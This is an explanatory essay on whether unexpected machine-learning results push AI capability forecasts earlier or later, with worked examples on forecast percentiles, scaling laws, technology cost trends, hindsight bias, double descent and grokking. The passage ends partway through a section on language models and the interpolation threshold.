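# Are surprises in machine learning research symmetric for capability forecasts?

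## The question and where it came from

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a given task, from passing a particular exam to doing most of the work that people do at computers. Forecasters usually extend a trend, but researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, keep getting results they did not expect. Some of these results make AI systems capable sooner than the trend implied, and others delay them. A forecaster who expects more surprises should be less certain about the date, and should also move the central estimate unless the two kinds of surprise balance.

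The question came up in a short online exchange in May 2022. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just announced Gato, a single system that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the paper behind the announcement, describes training one neural network on 604 distinct tasks. Earlier networks had tended to lose old skills as they learned new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and one commenter took Gato as a sign that the problem was easing. Training Gato had also taken much less computing power than training the largest language models of the day, so the commenter thought it hard to know what longer training or faster hardware might bring out. Two older findings, double descent and grokking, added to this wariness. In double descent, a model's error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. In grokking,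 a model that has only memorised its examples starts, long afterwards, to handle new ones correctly. The commenter had expected neither, and concluded that "my prior is that unexpected stuff happens."

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, replied. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) He agreed that timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach some level, should allow for surprises. But he wrote that surprises could go in either direction, and researchers might just as well find that enlarging their models no longer helped as much as it used to. He had not expected double descent or grokking either, and as far as he knew they had had roughly zero effect on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Gato had not surprised him. When the commenter took this to mean that possible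 surprises left his timelines unchanged, Shah corrected this: "it makes them wider on both ends."

His reply makes a claim about direction and a claim about importance, and it gives a piece of advice. Any of the three could be wrong even if the other two are right.

It is hard to dispute that progress can be faster or slower than expected, but this does not show that both kinds of surprise are equally common. Shah mentioned that scaling could slow down, but he named no surprise of that kind that had already happened. The one experimental result he has described as a massive update for himself was a surprise in the faster direction. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the team video game Dota 2, worked with a standard learning algorithm, while Shah had thought it would require new methods for breaking long tasks into parts. One forecaster's biggest surprise is weak evidence about a whole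 field, but it does not suggest that fast and slow surprises are balanced.

The remark about double descent and grokking weakens the commenter's argument more. The commenter had treated two scientific shocks as evidence of how likely shocks are in capability, meaning what AI systems can do. If neither finding changed what the best systems could do, neither is much evidence about how often capability jumps or stalls. A participant objected that practically every leading system relied on double descent. Shah did not think so, though he admitted he had not kept up with the literature for a year or so.

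Those two claims do not fully support the advice. A forecaster can widen both ends of a forecast but widen one much more than the other. To leave the middle where it was, the forecaster has to believe that fast and slow surprises roughly balance once likelihood and size are both taken into account, and "cuts both ways" does not establish that. The advice also fits poorly with the remark about importance. If the famous surprises had no effect on capability, the case for widening the forecast at all has to rest on other surprises, which Shah did not name.

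A forecaster could give three answers. The symmetric answer is that fast and slow surprises roughly balance, so expecting more of them widens a forecast without moving its middle. The fast-leaning answer is that unexpected results mostly make capabilities arrive sooner, so people who extend the trend predict dates that are too late. The slow-leaning answer is that most unforeseen events are problems, as in construction, so capabilities arrive later than predicted.

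### Networks, losses and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a stretch of text or the screen of a video game, and computes an output, such as a guess at the next word or a joystick movement. Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, and the largest well-trained language model publicly known at the time had around 500 billion.

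Training sets a network's parameters. Engineers gather a large set of examples, called the training data. A program repeatedly runs the network on these examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make them less wrong. This measure is called the training loss. For a language model, it is typically the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In base-2 logarithms, a model that gave the right word one chance in four has a loss of 2 on that word. The loss is 1 at one chance in two, and zero at certainty. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that learning is what happens when a model updates its weights. These updates also cause catastrophic forgetting, because the adjustments for a new task overwrite the ones that served an old task.

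Loss falls as engineers enlarge the network, add data and spend more computing power on training, and the fall is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula to it. Such a formula is a scaling law. A simple version is

*L* = *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power that goes into training, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose that *b* is 0.05. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, and the next factor of ten takes off another 11% of what remains. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Researchers can fit the line to small, cheap models and read off what a large one ought to achieve. The slowdown that Shah mentioned would show up as a large model whose loss sat above the line.

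Few people outside the laboratories care about loss itself. To find out what a model can do, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare models with each other and from year to year. For game-playing systems, one such benchmark was a suite of 57 Atari games. Predicting a benchmark score from a predicted loss is much less reliable than predicting the loss from a scaling law, so a score can surprise people even when the loss prediction was accurate.

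### How to read a forecast of a date

A forecaster who takes uncertainty seriously gives a probability distribution instead of a single year, spreading 100% of the probability over all possible dates, with a share for "never" if needed. Forecasters usually report the distribution by percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event will have happened. The event is as likely to come before the 50th percentile, or median, as after it. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side.

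Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report is a well-known example. Cotra estimated when someone could train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, which leaves a little over 20% for after 2100 or never. The probability rises 40 points in the 21 years after 2031, and then about 30 points in the next 48 years.

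Forecasts with much earlier medians have the same shape. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting transformative AI soon. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for dates beyond January 2037. The median therefore falls between January 2029 and January 2033, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The late end of the interval is much further from the median than the early end because an event that has not happened yet could come arbitrarily late but no earlier than the present.

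### What depends on the answer

Cotra's report shows that a forecast can shift by years depending on whether the factors its model omits cancel out. The model covered computing power, and Cotra then listed what it left out. Transformative AI might come later than the model implied because good data might be hard to get, concrete plans always run into extra problems, or research might stall. It might come sooner because someone might find a less demanding route, or because a system with very uneven abilities might be transformative before a balanced one existed. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded the median from 2052 to 2050. Shah, who reviewed the report well before the Gato exchange, disagreed. Making such systems reliable enough to use would take time, and a public backlash might delay them further, so on that point alone he was inclined to move the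 median to 2055 or 2060. By the time of the Gato discussion, he felt that his dates were slightly too late and that 2045 might be closer.

Shah could name the difficulties he gave as reasons, so they were not quite surprises. He moved the middle of his forecast for known omissions and widened both ends for unknown surprises, but the line between the two is not sharp. A commenter on Ord's essay gave the example of a job that looks like four months when written out step by step, but that the planner expects to take six. The extra two months cover delays, not all of which the planner can name in advance. If AI research is like that, the median forecast should already allow for surprises that slow progress.

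A forecaster who leaves the median alone is also making a judgment about surprises. Suppose the forecast is a bell curve centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of six years, so that about two-thirds of the probability falls between 2034 and 2046. To allow for surprises, the forecaster could raise the standard deviation to nine years or shift the whole curve by three years.

| Forecast | Median | Chance before 2032 | Chance after 2048 |
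|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2040 | 9% | 9% |
| Wider, same median | 2040 | 19% | 19% |
| Three years earlier, same width | 2037 | 20% | 3% |
| Three years later, same width | 2043 | 3% | 20% |

Widening the forecast without shifting it doubles the chance of an early arrival. For someone who only needs to be ready by 2032, that has almost the same effect as moving the forecast three years earlier. But someone starting work that won't produce results until after 2048 has a 19% chance of having that long if the forecast is widened, and a 3% chance if it is moved earlier.

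Ord's essay is largely about decisions of this kind. On his own timelines, a book has about a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter, which leaves 80% of its expected value, and he concludes that slow projects such as books and new organisations are worth pursuing alongside urgent ones. One commenter accepted the broad distribution but still thought that most people should plan for early dates, because an early arrival would be more dangerous and it is easier to aim work at a world that still resembles the present one. Anyone who agrees will consider a mistake about the early end of the distribution worse than an equal mistake about the late end, and will especially want to know whether surprises tend to make progress faster than forecast.

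According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of that year calls new AI capabilities unpredictable, which is a reason to make forecasts wider but not to make them earlier or later. Individual forecasters do see a direction in their surprises. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where SWE stands for software engineering, a forecaster describes finding two new models, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, well above expectation. The forecaster
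 made only a small revision at first, since some releases are bound to be larger jumps than others. When the next model, Opus 4.6, also beat the raised expectation, the forecaster counted the repetition among the main reasons for a larger change of view. Shah could accept these revisions because they came after the results. The harder question is whether a run of faster-than-expected results justifies forecasting earlier dates before the next result is known.

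## What counts as a surprise, and what "symmetric" can mean

The forecaster who found Opus 4.5 well above expectation was describing a private judgment, which other people can check only if the forecaster wrote the expectation down first. Counting surprises, and comparing fast ones with slow ones, requires a stricter definition than the ordinary sense of surprise as a feeling. Here, a surprise is an outcome to which a forecast stated beforehand assigned low probability. An outcome is therefore surprising only relative to a baseline, the particular forecast or trend it departed from. Capability at a given date is higher than the baseline in a fast surprise and lower in a slow one.

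### Measuring a surprise

The simplest measure of surprise is *p*, the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Researchers often turn it into a score, −log *p*, which grows as *p* shrinks. The same formula gives a language model's loss on a single word. In base-2 logarithms, an outcome with one chance in ten scores 3.3 and one in a hundred scores 6.6. The scores of independent surprises add up, so two one-in-ten results together score the same as a single one-in-a-hundred result. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions for use in brain research and calls this one Shannon surprise because it comes from Claude Shannon's information theory.

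The score has two defects for capability forecasts. It has no direction, so an arrival that was 5% likely scores 4.3 whether it came early or late. It also depends on how finely the forecaster divides up the possible outcomes. Under the earlier bell curve, centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of six years, even the most likely month has only about a 0.55% chance. An arrival in that month scores 7.5, although no arrival could be closer to the forecast. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) objects more generally that the formula uses unlikely events as a proxy for unexpected ones.

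The percentile at which the outcome fell avoids both problems. On the same curve, an arrival at the start of 2032 falls at the 9th percentile and one at the start of 2048 at the 91st. If a surprise is anything outside the 80% interval, 2032 is a fast surprise and 2048 a slow one. When the forecast is instead for the level of capability at a fixed date, a fast surprise falls at a high percentile. The distance between prediction and outcome is easier to read than a percentile, but it leaves out how sure the forecaster was. An arrival two years early is well within the expected range if the standard deviation is six years, but very unusual if it is six months.

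Percentiles can also be used to test a whole set of forecasts. If the forecasts are sound, the outcomes should spread evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth of them below the 10th and a tenth above the 90th. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) applies this check to forecasts of renewable-energy costs. The forecasts tended to lie above the observed costs, which looks like a run of fast surprises. The researchers then ran 500 simulations in which their forecasting model was correct by construction. The real pattern did not differ significantly from the simulated ones, so a record this short could lean to one side by chance.

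How much a surprise should change the next forecast is a separate question. Modirshanechi and his co-authors give the example of someone who expects a warm morning and opens the curtains on fresh snow. The person might be surprised by the snow itself, or by having to trust the weather forecast less from then on. Researchers measure the second kind, Bayesian surprise, by comparing a person's beliefs before and after the event. A closely related measure compares how likely the observation is if conditions have just changed with how likely it is if they have not. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the trend in AI has broken, and then sees a result nine times as likely after a break as under the old trend. The odds of a break were 1 to 9 and are now even, so the forecaster should give the old trend and a fresh start equal weight in the next forecast.

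### Anomalies, levels and methods

People often conflate three kinds of surprise in machine learning. The first is an anomaly, an experimental result that contradicts accepted theory. Double descent and grokking were raised as anomalies in the 2022 exchange. An anomaly may not change what any existing model can do. The second is an unexpected level of capability, meaning a test score or completed task that falls outside what somebody forecast for that date, whether or not it puzzles theorists. The third is an expected level of capability reached by an unexpected method.

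OpenAI Five surprised Shah because it played Dota 2 without the new techniques he had expected it to need. Someone who had forecast only the date, by extending a trend in game-playing, could have been exactly right and still learned something from the method. If long tasks did not need new techniques, then other goals that seemed to require them were closer than they looked. A surprise about method can also suggest slower progress. A model that reaches its predicted score with ten times the predicted computing power is on trend for capability, but the next step will take more computing power than the forecaster thought.

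Anomalies also require checking the study itself. The economist Eva Vivalt points out in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* that a result that surprises experts may come from a flawed study. If the study was well designed and other researchers can repeat it, the result may change how people understand the subject.

The same event can also be a fast surprise, a slow surprise or no surprise, depending on whose forecast is the baseline. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 2030. That would be a fast surprise relative to Cotra's 2020 report, but close to what Kokotajlo expected. Someone who was 95% sure it would arrive before 2029 would call it a slow surprise. A claim that the field was surprised therefore needs to specify whose forecasts it refers to and when they were made. The date matters because forecasters revise their forecasts.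 Opus 4.6 beat an expectation that its predecessor had already raised, so it would have been a bigger surprise relative to expectations from the year before.

### Four kinds of symmetry

"Surprises go both ways" could mean any of the following.

- Equal frequency: fast surprises are as common as slow ones.
- Equal size: the average fast surprise is as far from the baseline as the average slow one, in the units of the forecast.
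- Equal effect on capability: at a fixed date, surprises raise capability by as much as they lower it.
- Equal effect on the date: surprises bring a fixed capability forward by as many years as they put it back.

These can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a capability goal is ten doublings away (in the length of task a model can finish, for example), and the forecaster expects two doublings a year, give or take one. The actual rate is then as likely to be above the forecast as below it, and by the same amount.

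| Rate of progress | Time to reach the goal | Capability after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling a year | 10 years | 32 times today's |
| 2 doublings a year (baseline) | 5 years | 1,024 times today's |
| 3 doublings a year | 3.3 years | 32,768 times today's |

Measured in years, the slow surprise is much larger, since it delays the goal by five years and the fast one saves only 1.7. In general, if the goal is *G* doublings away and the rate is *r* doublings a year, the wait is *G*/*r* years. If the rate can be off by *d* in either direction, the possible delay is (*r* + *d*)/(*r* − *d*) times the possible saving, or three times in this example. As *d* approaches *r*, the delay grows without limit, but the saving stays below half the original wait.

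In raw capability, the fast surprise is much larger than the slow one. If today's capability is one unit, then after five years the fast surprise puts AI 31,744 units above the baseline, and the slow surprise puts it 992 units below. The two match only on a logarithmic scale, because each differs from the baseline by a factor of 32.

The forecaster could have stated the same uncertainty as time per doubling. Two doublings a year is one every six months, so suppose the forecast is six months per doubling, give or take three. The goal is then 2.5 years away in the fast case, 5 in the baseline and 7.5 in the slow case, so the dates are symmetric. But after five years the fast case is ten doublings ahead of the baseline, while the slow case is only 3.3 behind. Whether surprises are symmetric therefore depends on the scale, which people who call them symmetric usually don't specify.

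Some surprises leave the rate of progress unchanged. If progress runs at two doublings a year, a discovery that adds two doublings at once brings the goal one year closer, and an obstacle that sets progress back two doublings delays it by a year. One-off surprises of equal size are therefore symmetric in the date as well, which is why it matters whether a surprise was a single step or a lasting change of speed.

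Frequency and size can also offset each other. If each slow surprise subtracts a third of a doubling and each fast one adds a whole doubling, three slow surprises for every fast one leave the trend unchanged. Someone who only counted surprises would think progress was disappointing, even though the forecast date would be the same.

Equal frequency's one advantage over the other three is that it doesn't depend on the scale. An outcome that beats the baseline in doublings also beats it in raw capability and in years. For the same reason, as long as the median rate stays at two doublings a year, the median date in the example stays at five years however uncertain the forecaster is about the rate. The average wait does change, and is 6.1 years if the three rates in the table are equally likely.

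But if a surprise is an outcome outside the 80% interval, whether early and late surprises are equally common depends partly on the forecasters. A forecaster who sets the percentiles correctly will find a tenth of outcomes beyond each end, however lopsided the distribution is. If Kokotajlo's forecast is sound, for example, early and late surprises should be equally common, but the late ones would miss the median by far more. If most surprises are early, the forecasters set their percentiles too late and could have corrected for it.

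Benchmarks have a different problem, because their scores have a ceiling. A model forecast to score 97% can beat the forecast by at most 3 points but can fall short by up to 97. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together for a statistical test to separate and were near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow, which can be below 100%. Scores on such a benchmark can surprise only downward, so a lack of upward surprises is no evidence that progress has slowed.

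The same researchers distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models are just as hard to tell apart but score far below the ceiling. Stagnation looks like surprisingly slow progress, but they note that a new kind of model can start scores moving again. When every model scores near zero on a benchmark, only upward surprises are possible. Converting scores to odds helps a little, because odds have no upper limit. A score of 97% is odds of about 32 to 1, and doubling or halving those odds gives 98.5% or 94.2%. The conversion can't help once the remaining errors are mistakes in the answer key.

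### Fifty-three technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) provides evidence on whether surprises in technology in general balance on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From each past year, they forecast later costs using only the previous five yearly changes. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

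Their model is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (negative for a technology that is getting cheaper), and *n* is a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so nothing pulls the cost back to an old line after a bad year. In a model of that kind, surprises last. If shocks in different years are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

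*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past changes the forecaster used. The *τ* term comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend in the first place, a mistake that repeats every year. With five past changes the two terms are equal at five years. At 20 years they are 20 and 80, so most of the error in a long forecast comes from having the wrong slope. (Farmer and Lafond multiply by a further constant because they have to estimate *K* too.)

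The actual errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but their mean square was about twice as large. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next, which means surprises came in streaks. When they built this carry-over into the forecasts, the errors shrank by only a few percent, so a forecaster who has just seen progress beat the trend gains little from accounting for it.

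Farmer and Lafond rescaled the forecast errors, measured in log costs, for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast. The rescaled errors fitted a Student *t* distribution, which is symmetric and has heavier tails than the normal curve. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant bias toward fast or slow surprises. Further out, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though they had much less data.

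Their forecast for solar panel prices is symmetric in logarithms, so it treats no progress and twice the expected progress, measured in logarithms, as equally large surprises. They expected prices to keep falling about 10% a year from 2013, which would leave the 2030 price at less than a fifth of the 2013 price. They also gave about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than in 2013. The symmetry implies an equal chance that the price would fall to about a thirtieth of its 2013 level or below.

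The choice of technologies could exclude some slow surprises. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using the complete records, including the years being forecast, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. AI has clearly been improving so far, but a forecaster today does not know whether it will keep improving.

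Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger yearly shocks. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year with yearly shocks of around 24%, while the cost of American milk fell by about 2% a year with shocks of around 2%. If AI follows that pattern, its fast progress is a reason to expect large surprises, but not to expect them in a particular direction.

The surprises discussed so far are relative to an extended trend. Measuring them against a different trend might make little difference. Wright's law ties cost to the total number of units ever produced instead of to time, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the law's errors usually have the same sign as the time trend's errors and are similar in size. Expert forecasts are different. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three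 for several decades, so the experts repeatedly had slow surprises. Experts have erred the other way on solar power, according to *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), which finds even the most aggressive scenarios from international climate and energy bodies too pessimistic.

Their own forecast follows an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then levels off. They expect solar to supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours of energy a year by 2050, with a median of about 85. The top of that range is 205 petawatt-hours above the median and the bottom is 67 below, so the longer tail is on the fast side when measured in units of energy. As ratios, the top is 3.4 times the median and the median is 4.7 times the bottom, so the longer tail is on the slow side.

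### What to ask about each case

Research findings in AI rarely have as many as 6,391 forecasts to check them against, but a reader can at least compare cases by asking the same questions about each.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who expected what beforehand? | A dated forecast with a probability or an interval. A prediction in print is weaker evidence, and a later recollection weaker still |
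| What did researchers see? | The result itself, and whether other groups could repeat it |
| Did frontier practice change? | Evidence that developers of the most capable models trained or used them differently as a result |
| In which direction, and by how much? | Years gained or lost, or the compute-equivalent gain: the factor of extra computing power that would have given the same improvement |
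| Did the effect last? | Whether it was a single step, a lasting change in the rate, or a gap that later work closed |

The question about prior expectations is usually the hardest to answer. Shah's remark that he had not expected double descent is a recollection without a stated probability, and so is the commenter's. There are good reasons not to rely on recollections.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Readers who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won rated the chance of that outcome, judging from the account, at 57%. Readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, against 21% from those told nothing. Being told that an outcome had happened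 raised its rating for all 24 outcomes tested. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds, and the odds rose more for outcomes that had seemed less likely. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not known the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Hindsight distorts people's memory of their own forecasts in the same way. Fischhoff asked people for predictions before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, and later asked them to recall those predictions. According to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, they remembered giving higher probabilities to whatever they believed had happened, and lower ones to whatever they believed had not. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) reproduced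 both effects. They also found that people's probabilities came down again when they made a foresight judgment after a hindsight one, so the bias is not completely fixed.

A person can misremember a forecast and still sincerely call the outcome a shock. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. Similarly, a researcher who says "nobody saw this coming" may have felt surprised but be wrong about what was forecast.

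Hindsight mostly removes entries from a list of surprises. Suppose a forecaster gave an outcome a 6% chance and hindsight doubles the odds. The forecaster then remembers giving it about 11%, so it no longer counts as a surprise under a 10% cutoff. The remedy is to record predictions before the results are known. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a platform that Vivalt launched with two other economists, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, to collect predictions of research results before a study begins.

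Selective memory probably favors fast surprises over slow ones, though hindsight bias by itself does not. A breakthrough has a name, a paper and a launch date. When a promising method fails at larger scale, its developers may stop mentioning it, and no one has a reason to announce a year in which little improved. Someone who lists surprises from memory will tend to list the ones that were announced.

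Even with perfect memory, timing would bias the record toward early arrivals. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster made a hundred predictions, each with a median of 2030. By the end of 2026, any that have come true will have done so earlier than the median forecast, and nobody can yet tell how late the others will be. The forecaster can correct for this by comparing the number that came true by then with the number expected from the probabilities written down in 2022. If the forecasts gave each prediction a 15% chance of coming true by the end of 2026, fifteen early arrivals would be no surprise.

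## Double descent and grokking

In the 2022 exchange, Shah judged that double descent and grokking had roughly zero effect on frontier models. Whether he was right depends on when each phenomenon occurs, since one that requires special conditions may never affect a model trained without them.

### The classical curve and its second half

In the standard account, a model with too few parameters misses real patterns, an error that statisticians call bias. A model with too many also fits accidents of its particular sample, so a different sample would have produced a noticeably different model. This sensitivity to the sample is called variance. As a model grows, bias falls and variance rises, so error on new data, the test error, falls and then rises in a U shape. The usual advice was to stop near the bottom. By this account, a model that fitted its training data perfectly was well past that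 point. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's warning that such a model "will typically generalize poorly", meaning that it will do badly on examples outside its training data.

Double descent is what happens to test error when researchers keep enlarging a model past the bottom of the U-shaped error curve, against the usual advice. The error climbs to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. It then falls again, often below the bottom of the U.

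Two data points are enough to reproduce the whole double descent curve. Suppose a courier charges €1 plus €1 per kilogram, and a customer tries to work out the tariff from two receipts. A 1 kg parcel cost €2. A 1.1 kg parcel should have cost €2.10, but the clerk mistakenly charged €2.30. The customer fits rules with more and more parameters and tests each on a 2 kg parcel, for which the correct price is €3.

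| Parameters | Form of the rule | Prediction for 2 kg | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always zero | €0.00 | €3.00 |
| 1 | The same price for every parcel | €2.15 | €0.85 |
| 2 | A fixed charge and a rate per kilogram | €5.00 | €2.00 |
| 4 | A fixed charge, a rate, and a separate correction for each receipt | €2.57 | €0.43 |

With two parameters, exactly one rule fits both receipts. The parcels differ by only 100 grams, so a 20-cent mistake changes the rate by €2 per kilogram, and the rule comes out absurd, with a fixed charge of minus €1 and a rate of €3 per kilogram. Test error peaks at the threshold because the model has to reproduce every mistake in the data and has no spare parameters that would let it do so without distorting its other predictions.

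The four-parameter rule adds a separate correction for each receipt, which applies only to that parcel. Infinitely many settings now agree with both receipts, including the absurd rule with both corrections at zero, so the result depends on how the fitting method chooses among them. A common method takes the settings whose squares have the smallest sum. That sum is 10 for the absurd rule, but the smallest possible is about 1.8, with a fixed charge of €0.82, a rate of €0.87 and corrections of €0.30 and €0.52. The second correction is about 21 cents larger than the first, which matches the clerk's mistake almost exactly, and neither correction affects the price of a new parcel.

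The example is contrived, and the absurd rule would give the right price for another 1 kg parcel. But Belkin and his co-authors show the same thing with ten data points and a more realistic model, which adds up many randomly chosen functions and adjusts only the weight on each. The fitted curve passes through all ten points with either 40 or 4,000 functions, but with 4,000 it is smoother and the overall size of the weights is about 159, compared with 695 for 40. Training a neural network in small steps seems to favor small weights in a similar way, though the mathematics is clear only for simplified networks.

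*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures how many parameters image classifiers effectively use. Past the threshold, that number keeps growing on the training data but shrinks on new data. Similarly, the courier's corrections matter only for the old receipts.

### The experiments that made it famous

In their main demonstration, Belkin and colleagues trained a model of the same random-function type on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of functions. Test error followed the U-shaped curve and then peaked at 10,000 functions, one per image, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more functions, the model improved dramatically and outperformed the best small model. The best result came from the limit of infinitely many functions. For a simple neural network trained on 4,000 images, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, as expected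 if the network must fit ten numbers per image, one for each digit. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave a similar curve, so the effect isn't limited to neural networks.

Double descent wasn't entirely new either. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces similar observations to work by Manfred Opper in 1995, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses this history to argue that double descent is hardly a modern phenomenon. Belkin's group suggested two reasons why so few people had noticed it. The peak is narrow, so an experiment with widely spaced model sizes can miss it. Practitioners also flatten the peak by stopping training when test error stops improving and by using regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise.

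In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the effect in the networks that practitioners were using. They replaced 15% of the training labels with random ones, then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at many widths for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked where the network was just wide enough to fit its training set, and the full-width network was well past the peak.

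Their main theoretical step was to replace parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of examples in the training set. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again in a single run. Additional data moves the peak toward larger models, so a model that was past it can end up at it. In a German-to-English translation task, some networks did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

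Without the noisy labels, ResNet18 showed only a plateau on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, though it still showed a peak on the harder CIFAR-100. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author, was at OpenAI, so at least one leading developer knew about the effect by the end of 2019.

Theorists can now explain most of what was surprising about double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent is compatible with splitting error into bias and variance. The old account was wrong only to assume that variance must keep rising as a model grows. Exact formulas exist for linear regression and some other simple models, but a complete theory is still missing, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

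### Grokking

Grokking appeared in an even more artificial setting. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. On such a clock 2 × 49 is 98, which is the same as 1, so 1 divided by 2 is 49. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to learn the arithmetic from examples. For division, the researchers trained them on half of the table's 9,312 entries.

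The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, which would have looked like memorising. On the other half of the table, it showed little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy there then rose and was close to perfect near a million steps, long after most practitioners would have stopped the run.

Power's group chose that run's settings to show how late the change could come. They switched off weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters toward zero during training. In a related task, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most other techniques. Having less training data also lengthened the wait. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point made the wait 40–50% longer, so removing five points would make it roughly six times as long. With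 larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose more or less together, so there was little grokking.

Power and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations of the numbers and found them arranged in a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues later traced the late improvement to a structured mechanism that gradually grows stronger in the network's weights, according to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025). The mechanism represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by combining rotations, much as a clock hand does. So the jump in accuracy comes at the end of a steady process that the accuracy score doesn't show.

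The delay seems to depend on whether a network memorises faster than it learns the rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured how long networks of different sizes took to learn clock division and to memorise an equivalent quantity of random answers. Small networks learned division faster than they could memorise, so they generalised with no delay. Larger networks memorised more quickly, and above a certain size they memorised faster than they learned division. Grokking began at roughly that size. More data slows memorising, and the fitted curves implied that no network of any size would grok consistently on clocks with more than about 168 hours. On clocks with 197 and 199 hours, no size tested showed the delay in all ten runs.

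Other groups have produced grokking outside arithmetic, but it took deliberate effort. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and showed that adding irrelevant inputs to the data can cause it. These results make grokking less mysterious. They also suggest that it needs an unusual combination of model, data and settings, so there is reason to doubt that it happens by itself in a commercial training run.

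### Which side of the threshold language models are on

Large language models mostly don't have enough capacity to fit their entire training sets, so they are not past the interpolation threshold. Leading systems would have to be past it to rely on double descent, as one participant in the exchange believed they do.

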